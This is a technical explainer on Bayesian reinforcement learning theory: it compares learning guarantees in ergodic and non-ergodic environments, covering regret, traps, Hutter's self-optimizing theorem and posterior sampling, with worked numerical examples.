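# Bayesian reinforcement learning in ergodic and non-ergodic environments: what is guaranteed in each

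## Agents, environments and what ergodicity means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment whose workings it does not know. After each action, the agent observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent starts with a list of possible environments and a degree of belief in each. It revises those beliefs as it makes observations and uses them to choose its actions.

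Most of the strong results about the long-run performance of reinforcement learning agents assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Environments where this is possible are roughly what is meant by "ergodic". Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that Atari games are like this, because an agent that loses returns to the start of the same game. A robot that drives off a cliff cannot start again, and it learns nothing from the fall. Where some mistakes are permanent, the usual proofs fail, and the remaining guarantees are weaker or need extra assumptions.

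### The interaction loop

The agent and environment take turns. At time step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given any history. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible percept given any history and action. Both may depend on the whole history.

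Leike assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The limit on rewards restricts little, since any bounded rewards can be shifted and scaled into this range without changing which policies are best. The model also places the agent outside its environment, which suits a chess program better than a robot made of the same matter as its surroundings. The model has to represent a wrecked robot as an agent whose reward stays at 0 whatever it does.

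Most of the literature studies a narrower class of environments, Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, each observation is a state, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can act optimally without remembering the rest of the history. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, where each action has fixed odds of each reward. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* shows how to turn any environment into an MDP by treating each history as a state. But histories only grow, so no state in such an MDP ever recurs, and theorems that rely on revisiting states don't apply.

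### Value, discounting and the effective horizon

An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so theorists usually give later rewards less weight. Let $\gamma_k$ be the weight on the reward at step $k$, with a finite total, and let $\Gamma_t$ be the sum of all weights from step $t$ onwards. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$, at step $t$, is

$$V^\pi_\nu(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big].$$

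Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ makes the value a weighted average of future rewards, so it stays between 0 and 1 at every step. The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the highest value any policy can reach from $h$.

The effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that hold nearly all the remaining discount weight. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is the smallest $k$ with $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon$. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1, the horizon never changes. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is always 459 steps. With weights $1/k^2$ and the same tolerance, it grows in proportion to the agent's age, reaching about 99,000 steps when the agent is at step 1,000. Several of the theorems depend on the choice of discount, because an agent with a lengthening horizon can explore, or recover from a mistake, for ever longer periods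 while losing a vanishing share of its value.

### Prior, posterior and the Bayes-optimal policy

In 2002 Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, set out the Bayesian version of the problem in the generality that later work uses. The agent has a finite or countable class of candidate environments and gives each candidate $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$ above zero, the weights adding up to 1. The true environment, $\mu$, belongs to the class; the agent just does not know which member it is. Write $\nu(h)$ for the probability that $\nu$ assigns to the percepts in history $h$, given the actions in it. The mixture is the weighted average of the candidates, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior weights:

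$$\xi(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(h),\qquad w(\nu\mid h)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}.$$

A candidate that predicted the history better than the mixture did gains weight, and one that predicted it worse loses weight.

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes two toy environments. In HeavenHell, going left at the first step leads to heaven, with the best outcome at every step for ever, and going right leads to hell, with the worst. Its mirror image swaps the two directions. Suppose the prior is 0.4 on HeavenHell and 0.6 on the mirror image, and the reward is 1 in heaven and 0 in hell. Suppose also that there is a signpost, which the original lacks, that points towards heaven four times in five. The agent sees it pointing left. That reading has probability 0.8 in HeavenHell and 0.2 in the mirror image, so its mixture probability is $0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2=0.32+0.12=0.44$.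 Dividing each product by this sum gives a posterior weight of 0.73 on HeavenHell and 0.27 on the mirror image, so the agent should go left, although its prior favoured going right.

The Bayes-optimal policy is the policy with the highest expected reward under the mixture. The value of a fixed policy under the mixture is the average of its values in the candidate environments, weighted by the agent's beliefs, $V^\pi_\xi=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)V^\pi_\nu$. The Bayes-optimal policy takes into account what the agent will learn later. In the example, an agent without a signpost goes right and expects 0.6. An agent that can read the signpost first without losing any reward expects 0.8, so reading it is part of the Bayes-optimal plan. An agent that knew the truth would get 1 in either environment. Hutter proves that, in general, the best value under a mixture is never higher than the weighted average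 of the best values in its members. He also notes that a mixture of MDPs is in general not an MDP, so a Bayes-optimal agent may act differently on two visits to the same state because it knows more the second time.

### Regret and asymptotic optimality

How good is a learner that started out ignorant? One measure is regret, the reward it has forgone compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start. After $m$ steps,

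$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

An agent that has to learn cannot avoid some regret. If regret grows more slowly than $m$, it is called sublinear and the loss per step goes to zero, whereas if it grows in proportion to $m$, the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per step forever. A class of environments is learnable when a single learning method has vanishing regret per step in every environment in the class.

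In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses a discounted version. She weights the reward at step $n$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^n$, so that total reward and regret lie between 0 and 1, and asks whether regret goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $m$. Results of this form often use a different policy for each $\gamma$, chosen in advance to suit how far ahead the agent is meant to look.

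Theorists usually measure a learner by its regret in the worst environment of the class or by its average regret over the prior, because regret in a single environment is little evidence of how good the learner is. The two measures can differ a lot. With the prior above and no signpost, going right has zero regret in the mirror image and regret $m$ in HeavenHell, so its worst-case regret is $m$ and its Bayesian regret is $0.4m$. A Bayesian bound implies a worst-case bound, since regret in $\mu$ is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $w(\mu)$. For $N$ equally likely environments, the worst-case bound is larger by a factor of $N$, as Kosoy remarks of her own bound. For an environment with a tiny prior weight, the implied bound is close to useless.

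The other measure, asymptotic optimality, asks whether the gap $V^*_\mu(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)$ goes to zero along the histories that the agent itself produces. Leike distinguishes several forms of it:

- Strong: the gap goes to zero with probability 1.
- In mean: the expected gap goes to zero. The agent may go on making bad mistakes for ever, provided that their probability dwindles.
- Weak: the running average of the gap over time goes to zero with probability 1. Bad mistakes may keep happening for certain, provided that they take up a vanishing share of the time.

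Strong asymptotic optimality implies both of the others, neither of which implies the other. Leike gives an example of a learner that has very low regret but isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses only ten units of reward in the first 1,000 steps. Yet under geometric discounting its value falls short of optimal by at least $1-\gamma$ at each of those steps, which recur forever.

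The opposite failure matters far more here: an agent can be asymptotically optimal and still have the largest possible regret. Suppose an agent in HeavenHell goes right, into hell. Before that first action, the gap between the best available value and the agent's own is 1. From the second step on, both values are 0, so the agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, but its regret after 1,000 steps is 1,000, the maximum. Regret compares the agent with a policy that chose well at the fork, while asymptotic optimality compares it with the best policy from its current position, and in hell all policies are equally good. An optimality theorem of this kind therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay out of trouble, only that it will eventually do as well as possible from the situation it is in.

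### A ladder of reachability

Whether an agent can return to a state it has left depends on which states it can reach from which others. Finite MDPs have a standard hierarchy of reachability conditions, and *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) defines all but the lowest.

The strongest condition is that the agent reaches every state from every other in finite expected time, whatever policy it follows. Suppose an MDP has two states, A and B, and two actions, one that switches states with probability 0.9 and one that switches with probability 0.1. Under any policy, the agent keeps returning to both states. A unichain MDP meets the same condition except for states that the agent leaves for good. The example becomes unichain if we add a starting state C that leads to A under either action and that the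 agent never revisits.

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other. For example, an MDP with states A and B and the actions "stay" and "switch" is communicating. An agent that always stays in A never learns what B is like, but it could switch to B and come back. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an equivalent test, which is that every policy that gives each action positive probability in each state keeps returning to all the states.

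Adding the one-way starting state C to this pair makes the MDP only weakly communicating. A and B form a closed set in which each state is reachable from the other, and the agent leaves C for good under any policy.

The most general case is multichain. For example, from a starting state S, "left" leads to a state L and "right" to a state R, and neither L nor R has an exit. L and R are then two separate closed sets, and the first move determines which one the agent stays in. HeavenHell has this structure. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that larger multichain MDPs can be divided in the same way into communicating sets of states and states that the agent only passes through.

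The important distinction is between weakly communicating and multichain MDPs, and it concerns the gain, which is the long-run average reward per step. In a communicating or weakly communicating MDP, the best possible gain is the same from every state, because an agent in a poor region can reach the best one in finite expected time, and the reward it loses on the way doesn't change the long-run average. In a multichain MDP, the best possible gain can depend on the agent's current state, and therefore on what it has already done.

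Unreachable states can impair learning even when no action is dangerous. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Programmers usually define its states as every combination of position and speed within set limits, but some combinations are physically impossible. For example, the car cannot be moving right at the leftmost point, because it would have needed a run-up from beyond the edge. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, which means that they assume the best about anything they have not yet seen. They keep trying to reach the impossible states, so their regret grows linearly.

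### Which sense of "ergodic"

Authors use "ergodic" for different conditions. Hutter calls an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, and adds that others often require this of every policy. Leike uses that stricter definition, as do Tuynman and colleagues. Leike also uses "weakly communicating" for what nearly everyone else calls communicating, so a theorem about weakly communicating environments in his thesis does not cover the one-way starting state C.

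For finite MDPs, Hutter's condition is equivalent to the MDP being communicating. If one policy keeps visiting every state, then every state is reachable from every other. Conversely, if every state is reachable from every other, an agent that acts at random will keep visiting them all. From here on, "ergodic" means that some policy can get from any state to any other, and "ergodic under every policy" refers to the strongest condition. Under that condition, an agent gathers information about every state whatever it does, while in an MDP that is only communicating, it has to explore deliberately.

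In a second sense, a random process is "ergodic" when the average of a quantity over one long run equals its average over many parallel runs. This sense concerns average reward, not which states an agent can reach, and it comes up only in connection with repeated bets.

### How far back, and at what cost

Two numbers measure how forgiving an ergodic MDP is. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the best route:

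$$D=\max_{s\ne s'}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi[\text{time to reach } s' \text{ from } s].$$

The diameter is infinite if any state is unreachable from another, so even the harmless state C makes it infinite. Fruit and colleagues avoid this by measuring the diameter of only the communicating part.

The bias of a state is the total reward, above or below the long-run average, that an agent following the optimal policy expects to collect when it starts there. The difference between two states' biases is the extra total reward the agent expects from starting in one rather than the other. The bias span $H$ is the largest such difference, and it is at most the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

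Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 per step. An agent can move from A to B in one step, but each attempt to return succeeds with probability 0.1. Returning takes ten steps on average, so the diameter is $D=10$. The bias span $H$ measures the reward lost on the way back. If B gives no reward, the agent loses 1 per step and $H=10$. If B gives 0.9, the agent loses only 0.1 per step, so $H=1$ while $D$ is still 10. Regret bounds can use either $D$ or $H$, and those that use $H$ are tighter.

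They are also harder to use, because the agent typically has to know $H$ or an upper bound on it beforehand. Tuynman and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to find a tight upper bound on $H$ cannot be bounded in terms of $H$ and the numbers of states and actions alone. Their hard case has three states and a reward $R$ that determines which of two policies is best. If $R$ is just under one half, the best policy reaches its destination easily and $H=1/2$. If $R$ is just over one half, the best policy depends on a transition that happens with a small probability $p$, and $H$ jumps to $R(1+p)/p$, which is about 50 for $p=0.01$. To tell the two cases apart, the agent must learn whether $R is above or below one half, and the number of samples this takes grows without limit as $R$ approaches one half. An agent that knows the bias span in advance therefore already knows a lot about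 how bad mistakes can be.

### What counts as a trap

Informally, a trap is a state which, once the agent has entered it, forces regret to grow linearly. Kosoy makes this precise for finite MDPs by way of actions. Let $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ be the best normalised discounted value that an agent can obtain after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let

$$Q^0(s,a)=\lim_{\gamma\to1}Q(s,a,\gamma).$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, temporary losses shrink to zero and only permanent losses remain. The safe actions in a state are those with the highest $Q^0$. Every other action enters a trap, meaning that it reduces long-run value.

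In this sense, a set of states with no way out is a trap only if entering it lowers the best long-run average reward the agent can get. Heaven, for example, has no way out but is not a trap. At the fork at S, the agent can never leave L or R once it enters. If both give a reward of 1 per step, the choice is harmless and neither is a trap. If L gives 1 and R gives 0.9, going right is a trap, because the agent loses 0.1 per step forever. Traps therefore depend on the rewards, unlike reachability, which depends only on the transitions. Ergodic and weakly communicating MDPs contain no traps whatever their rewards, since the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. A multichain MDP may or may not contain traps.

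The definition uses expectations, so it also covers risk. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 1 per step forever, or take a shortcut with a 1% chance of permanent ruin. The shortcut has a $Q^0$ of at most 0.99, so it is a trap, even though it usually turns out well. If every available action carried the same 1% risk and had otherwise equal prospects, none of them would be a trap. An action is safe here if it is no worse in the long run than the best alternative, so a safe action can still be bad in a state with no good options.

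In general environments, states may never recur, so traps have to be defined by value alone. An action is a trap if, whatever the agent does afterwards, it can no longer obtain some of the long-run value that was available before. Leike's recoverability condition, which matters for Thompson sampling, also compares values rather than states. A trap need not look like a dead end to the agent, because it can lead into a large region where every state is reachable from every other and ordinary learning works well. The agent may then learn an excellent policy for a worse part of the environment.

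## A Bayesian agent among ergodic Markov decision processes

Hutter proved in 2002 that a Bayes-optimal agent learns to act well in an ergodic MDP, where no mistake is permanent, provided that it looks far enough ahead. This is not obvious, because the agent explores only when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it gives up to get it. The theorem also applies beyond MDPs. In any countable class of environments where some learning method works, the Bayes-optimal policy works too.

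### The self-optimizing theorem

Over a fixed number of steps $m$, and without discounting for now, the regret of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is $R_m(\pi,\nu)=U^*_\nu-U^\pi_\nu$, where $U^\pi_\nu$ is the policy's expected total reward and $U^*_\nu$ is the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve. Hutter calls policies self-optimizing if their regret per step, $R_m/m$, goes to zero in every environment of the class. He proves the following.

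*Suppose that for each $m$ there is a policy $\tilde\pi_m$ such that $R_m(\tilde\pi_m,\nu)/m\to0$ for every $\nu$ in the class. Then the policy that is Bayes-optimal for $m$ steps has the same property.*

The condition is necessary, since the Bayes-optimal policy cannot succeed where every policy fails. The theorem shows that it is also sufficient, even if the environments are not MDPs and do not resemble one another.

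The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy, $\pi_\xi$, with $\tilde\pi$, which the agent itself never has to know. By the linearity of value, a policy's expected reward under the mixture is an average over the candidates. By definition $\pi_\xi$ has the highest, so

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,U^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\;\ge\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,U^{\tilde\pi}_\nu .$$

Subtracting both sides from $\sum_\nu w(\nu)U^*_\nu$ turns rewards into regrets and reverses the inequality. In other words, no policy has lower Bayesian regret than $\pi_\xi$. Regret in the true environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $w(\mu)$, because no environment's regret is negative. This gives what Hutter calls the value difference relation:

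$$R_m(\pi_\xi,\mu)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,R_m(\tilde\pi,\nu).$$

If the regret of $\tilde\pi$ is at most $\Delta(m)$ in every environment, the sum on the right is also at most $\Delta(m)$, so the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in the true environment is at most $\Delta(m)/w(\mu)$.

In an infinite class, $\tilde\pi$ may learn at a different speed in each environment, with no common $\Delta(m)$. The theorem still holds, but without a rate. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite set of environments holds all but $\varepsilon$ of the prior weight. The environments outside this set add at most $\varepsilon$ to the weighted average regret per step, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Within the set, the regret per step eventually falls below $\varepsilon$ in every environment, so the weighted average over the whole class falls below $2\varepsilon$.

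A bandit with two levers shows that the factor $1/w(\mu)$ has a real effect. One lever always pays 0.6, and the agent knows this. The other either always pays 1, which has prior weight 0.01, or always pays 0. Let $\tilde\pi$ pull the unknown lever once and then always pull the better one. It loses 0.6 if the unknown lever pays 0 and nothing if it pays 1, so its Bayesian regret is $0.99\times0.6=0.594$. The Bayes-optimal agent's regret when the unknown lever pays 1 is therefore at most $0.594/0.01=59.4$.

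With 148 steps to go, that agent expects a total reward of 88.800 if it never tries the doubtful lever and 88.798 if it tries it first. It therefore never tries the lever, and if the lever is in fact good, the agent loses $148\times0.4=59.2$, almost exactly the bound. With 149 steps to go, it tries the lever at once. The agent expects the test to fail 99 times in 100, so it tries the lever only when enough steps remain for the gain from a rare success to outweigh the expected loss from failure.

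### Why ergodic MDPs meet the condition

To apply the theorem to ergodic MDPs, Hutter needs a suitable $\tilde\pi$, and he sketches a crude one. It picks actions at random for the first $k_0$ steps, then estimates every transition probability from the observed frequencies. For the rest of the $m$ steps, it follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact.

This costs reward in two ways. Exploration wastes at most $k_0$ units of reward, or $k_0/m$ per step. The estimates are off by about $k_0^{-1/2}$, the usual error for a frequency from that many samples, and this leads to a loss of the same order in average reward. The loss per step is therefore of order

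$$\frac{k_0}{m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_0}}.$$

With $k_0=m^{2/3}$, both terms equal $m^{-1/3}$. An agent that runs for a billion steps explores for a million of them, a thousandth of its lifetime, and then acts on estimates that are off by about a thousandth.

The constant in front of $m^{-1/3}$ depends on the MDP. In a finite class, the largest constant works for every MDP, so the Bayes-optimal policy's average loss is also of order $m^{-1/3}$. In an infinite class, the constants may be unbounded, and Hutter claims only convergence. Later methods reach a loss per step of order $m^{-1/2}$.

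The division by $w(\mu)$ makes the bound weak in practice. With a constant of 1, a prior weight of 1/100 and $m=10^9$, $\tilde\pi$ loses 0.001 per step, and the bound for the Bayes-optimal policy is $0.001/0.01=0.1$ per step, a tenth of the largest possible reward. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes a thousand times as many steps because of the cube root.

Ergodicity enters the argument where Hutter shows that random exploration samples every transition often enough. In an ergodic MDP with $n$ states, some route of at most $n-1$ transitions leads from any state to any other. At each step, a random choice among $|A|$ actions hits the right one with probability $1/|A|$, and the wanted transition then happens with probability at least $T_{\min}$, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the MDP. So from wherever it is, the agent reaches a given state within $n-1$ steps with probability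 at least

$$\left(\frac{T_{\min}}{|A|}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Because this holds from every state, an agent that misses can always try again, and the expected number of samples of each transition grows in proportion to $k_0$.

The guaranteed proportion can be tiny. With five states, two actions and $T_{\min}=0.1$, Hutter's lower bound on the expected number of samples of a given transition is $(k_0/5)\times0.05^5$, or about 0.06 after a million steps. Random exploration covers most MDPs of this size much faster, but a constant of 1 is optimistic for the worst ones.

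Now suppose that, in one of the five states, one of the two actions leads with probability 0.01 to a sixth state with no exit and no reward. A random explorer that spends a fifth of its time in the dangerous state falls into this trap after about 1,000 steps on average, long before its million steps are over. The lower bound on the chance of reaching other states is now zero. Once trapped, the agent collects no more samples from the other states and can't use what it has learned about good actions there. Longer exploration improves the estimates with little loss of reward in an ergodic MDP, but here it makes the agent more likely to fall into the trap, and the average loss approaches everything the optimal policy would have earned.

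The theorem can still apply when a trap makes this particular $\tilde\pi$ fail. If every environment in the class has the trap in the same place, and the agent can reach all the other states without the dangerous action, then a modified $\tilde\pi$ can omit that action and explore the rest. The Bayes-optimal policy is then self-optimizing as before. The condition fails for a class that contains both HeavenHell and its mirror image, because a different action leads to the trap in each.

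Bandits and classification tasks are special cases of ergodic MDPs, so the result covers them. Hutter adds that some classes of repeated games and partially observable environments also meet the condition, but defers the proofs. Legg and Hutter (2004) returned to the ergodic case in a technical report, *Ergodic MDPs Admit Self-Optimising Policies*. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) looked for sufficient conditions in countable classes where observations may depend on the past in any way.

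### Why the horizon has to grow

The Bayes-optimal policy in the theorem is different for each $m$. The theorem therefore covers an agent that knows in advance how long it will run, but does not cover a single agent that runs indefinitely.

A fixed-length horizon that moves forward with the agent does not solve the problem. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the example of an agent that can either wait or collect a one-time reward, which is worth $(k-1)/k$ at step $k$. An agent that always looks two steps ahead keeps waiting because the reward will be larger at the next step, so it never collects anything.

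Discounting with weights $\gamma_k$ that never change avoids this kind of inconsistency and gives a single Bayes-optimal policy for all time. The corresponding goal is strong asymptotic optimality. The same steps as before lead to

$$V^*_\mu(h)-V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu(h)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu\mid h)}\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big[V^*_\nu(h)-V^{\tilde\pi_t}_\nu(h)\big],$$

with posterior weights in place of prior weights. The proof now has to rule out that the posterior weight of the truth shrinks to zero and ruins the bound. The ratio of prior to posterior weight, $w(\mu)/w(\mu\mid h)$, equals $\xi(h)/\mu(h)$. If $\mu$ is the true environment, the expected value of this ratio after the next percept is at most its current value. A non-negative quantity with this property settles down to a finite limit with probability 1, so the posterior weight of the truth stays above zero. Since the ratio starts at 1,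 there is at most one chance in ten that the weight ever falls to a tenth of its prior value.

According to Leike, this version of the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's later statement of it did not make explicit which histories it refers to. The comparison policy $\tilde\pi_t$ must be close to optimal after the histories that the Bayes-optimal agent produces, rather than after its own. It takes over at step $t$, wherever the Bayes-optimal agent has ended up. In an ergodic MDP it can ignore the history and explore again from scratch, because it can still reach every state.

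An agent that starts again gives up the share of the remaining discount weight that falls in the exploration phase. For $d$ exploratory steps starting at step $t$, this share is $(\Gamma_t-\Gamma_{t+d})/\Gamma_t$. With $\gamma_k=1/k^2$ and $d=1{,}000$, it is about a half at step 1,000 and about 0.1% at step 1,000,000. With $\gamma_k=0.99^k$ and the same $d$, it is 99.996% at every step, so rewards after exploration would count for almost nothing.

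Hutter's condition is that $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ goes to 1. The value lost to any fixed number of exploratory steps then goes to 0, and the exploration phase can lengthen slowly enough that the value lost to it also goes to 0. The weights $1/k^2$ meet the condition and have a finite sum. Under geometric discounting the ratio is always $\gamma$, so the condition fails. In his 2006 paper, Hutter considers a horizon that grows with age rather natural, since people aged $k$ seldom plan more than $k$ years ahead.

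Under geometric discounting, the proof breaks down and the agent can in fact fail to learn the optimal action. In the two-lever example with $\gamma=0.99$, pulling the doubtful lever lowers the agent's expected immediate reward by $0.6-0.01=0.59$. The expected later gain is only $0.01\times0.4\times99=0.396$, where 99 is the total weight of all later steps relative to the present one. The agent therefore pulls the known lever. It learns nothing from this, so it faces the same calculation at every step and never tries the other lever. If that lever is good, the agent loses 0.4 per step for ever, even though the MDP has a single state and a wrong pull affects only one step's reward.

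A larger $\gamma$ would make this agent try the lever, but a smaller prior weight on the good case would stop it again. With discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, which behave much like $1/k^2$, the same agent pulls the doubtful lever at about step 295, when one step is a small enough part of its future. More generally, Leike notes that if the effective horizon is bounded, a bad prior can lock a Bayes-optimal agent into poor behaviour even when every MDP in the class is ergodic.

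Earlier Bayesian agents used either a preset horizon or geometric discounting. Hutter therefore describes his policy as the first purely Bayesian one that is self-optimizing over ergodic MDPs without a preset horizon.

### What the proof takes for granted

The bound divides by $w(\mu)$, so the true environment must be in the class. Leike considers this a weak assumption if the class is large enough, for example if it contains every computable environment. But the weights in such a class are very small. Hutter suggests weights of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. If $K$ is 100 and the constant is again 1, the bound on the average loss falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after $2^{300}$ steps, or about $2\times10^{90}$. This calculation also does not account for the traps in such a large class.

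The same division explains why the class has to be countable. Transition probabilities are real numbers, so there are uncountably many ergodic MDPs, and no prior can give each of them a weight above zero. Hutter therefore includes only those with rational or computable probabilities, which can approximate any ergodic MDP as closely as one likes. He says most of the results carry over to continuous priors under mild conditions, but he does not prove it.

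The theorem places no limit on computation. To choose its first action, the agent must consider every possible history up to the horizon, taking the best action at each of its own turns and averaging over the percepts the environment might return. With two actions and two percepts there are $4^m$ histories, or about $10^{60}$ for $m=100$. For bandits, Gittins found a shortcut in 1979. The agent computes one number for each lever separately and pulls the lever with the highest number. For larger classes, Leike says, Bayesian methods often require too much computation to be practical.

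As for ergodicity, Hutter himself wrote in 2006 that the real world lacks it, since losing an arm is irreversible.

### Pareto optimality

One property of the Bayes-optimal policy needs no condition on the class, so it holds even where there are traps. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proves by contradiction that $\pi_\xi$ is Pareto optimal. Suppose that some policy $\pi$ did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. All prior weights are above zero, so the weighted average of its values would be strictly higher:

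$$V^\pi_\xi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)V^\pi_\nu\;>\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu=V^{\pi_\xi}_\xi .$$

But $\pi_\xi$ has the highest value under the mixture, so no such $\pi$ exists.

Pareto optimality alone would allow a rival to gain a great deal in many environments in return for a tiny loss in one. Hutter therefore proves a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\big[V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu-V^\pi_\nu\big]\ge0.$$

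A rival's gains, weighted by the prior, cannot exceed its weighted losses. If the rival loses $\delta$ in only one environment $\lambda$, it can gain at most $\delta\,w(\lambda)/w(\eta)$ in another environment $\eta$. With the earlier prior of 0.4 on HeavenHell and 0.6 on its mirror image, and no signpost, the Bayes-optimal agent goes right. A rival that goes left loses 1 in the mirror image and gains 1 in HeavenHell, which is below the maximum of $0.6/0.4=1.5$.

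Neither Pareto optimality nor balanced Pareto optimality means that the agent does well. If the true environment is HeavenHell, the Bayes-optimal agent goes right, into hell, and stays there, yet it is Pareto optimal. The agent that goes left is also Pareto optimal, and Leike later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Balanced Pareto optimality favours going right only because of the prior, and would favour going left if the two prior weights were swapped.

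## Posterior sampling and its regret bounds when mistakes can be undone

A Bayes-optimal agent plans with its whole posterior, which takes far more computation than any real agent has. Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, uses the same beliefs with less computation. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then updates its beliefs and draws again. Thompson proposed this for bandits in 1933, and Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000 as a heuristic. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a regret bound for it under the name PSRL. Leike later extended the idea beyond MDPs, but the bounds below all concern MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, over $T$ steps.

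### One environment at a time

PSRL runs in episodes of a fixed length $\tau$. After each episode the environment puts the agent back in a starting state, but the agent keeps what it has learned. It begins with a prior over MDPs and repeats four steps:

1. At the start of episode $k$, compute the posterior from all the data so far.
2. Draw one MDP, $M_k$, from the posterior.
3. Work out the policy $\mu_k$ that is optimal in $M_k$ over $\tau$ steps.
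4. Follow $\mu_k$ until the episode ends, recording every transition and reward.

The agent only has to plan in one known MDP at a time, which is a routine calculation. It explores because the sampled MDPs vary, and it picks each policy with the posterior probability that the policy is optimal.

Posterior sampling can prevent the lock-in that geometric discounting causes. In the earlier example, one lever always gives 0.6, and a doubtful lever always gives 1 with prior probability 0.01 and otherwise always gives 0. A Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma=0.99$ never tries the doubtful lever. A PSRL agent with one-step episodes samples the good case with probability 0.01 at each step until it does so and tries the lever. If the lever is good, the agent loses 0.4 per step for an average of 99 steps before trying it, for an average loss of 39.6. If the lever is bad, the agent loses 0.6 once. The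 PSRL agent's Bayesian regret therefore never exceeds $0.01\times39.6+0.99\times0.6=0.99$. The agent that never tries the lever has an average regret of 0.004 per step, which adds up to more than 0.99 after 248 steps.

### The lemma that makes regret measurable

The proof rests on a simple observation. Given the data $H_k$ at the start of episode $k$, the agent's beliefs about the true MDP $M^*$ are the posterior, and $M_k$ is a draw from that same posterior. For any quantity $g$ that depends only on the MDP and the data,

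$$\mathbb{E}[g(M_k)\mid H_k]=\mathbb{E}[g(M^*)\mid H_k].$$

The expectation on the right averages over the environments the agent considers possible. The lemma therefore holds on average over the prior, not in each environment separately, so the resulting bounds are Bayesian.

Write $V^M_\mu$ for the expected reward of policy $\mu$ over one episode in the MDP $M$. The regret in episode $k$ is $V^{M^*}_{\mu^*}-V^{M^*}_{\mu_k}$, where $\mu^*$ is the optimal policy for the true MDP. This is awkward to bound, because the agent does not know $\mu^*$ and may never follow it. But $V^{M^*}_{\mu^*}$ is the optimal value of $M^*$, and $V^{M_k}_{\mu_k}$ is the optimal value of $M_k$, so by the lemma they have the same expectation. Swapping one for the other gives

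$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{M^*}_{\mu^*}-V^{M^*}_{\mu_k}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{M_k}_{\mu_k}-V^{M^*}_{\mu_k}\big].$$

The right-hand side no longer contains $\mu^*$. It is the amount by which the agent overestimates the value of the policy it is about to follow, and following that policy produces the data that correct the estimate.

The equation holds for the first episode of the two-lever example. The agent tries a bad lever with probability $0.01\times0.99$, losing 0.6, and ignores a good one with the same probability, losing 0.4. Its expected regret is $0.0099\times(0.6+0.4)=0.0099$. The overestimate is 1 when the agent draws the good case and the lever is bad, and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is also 0.0099.

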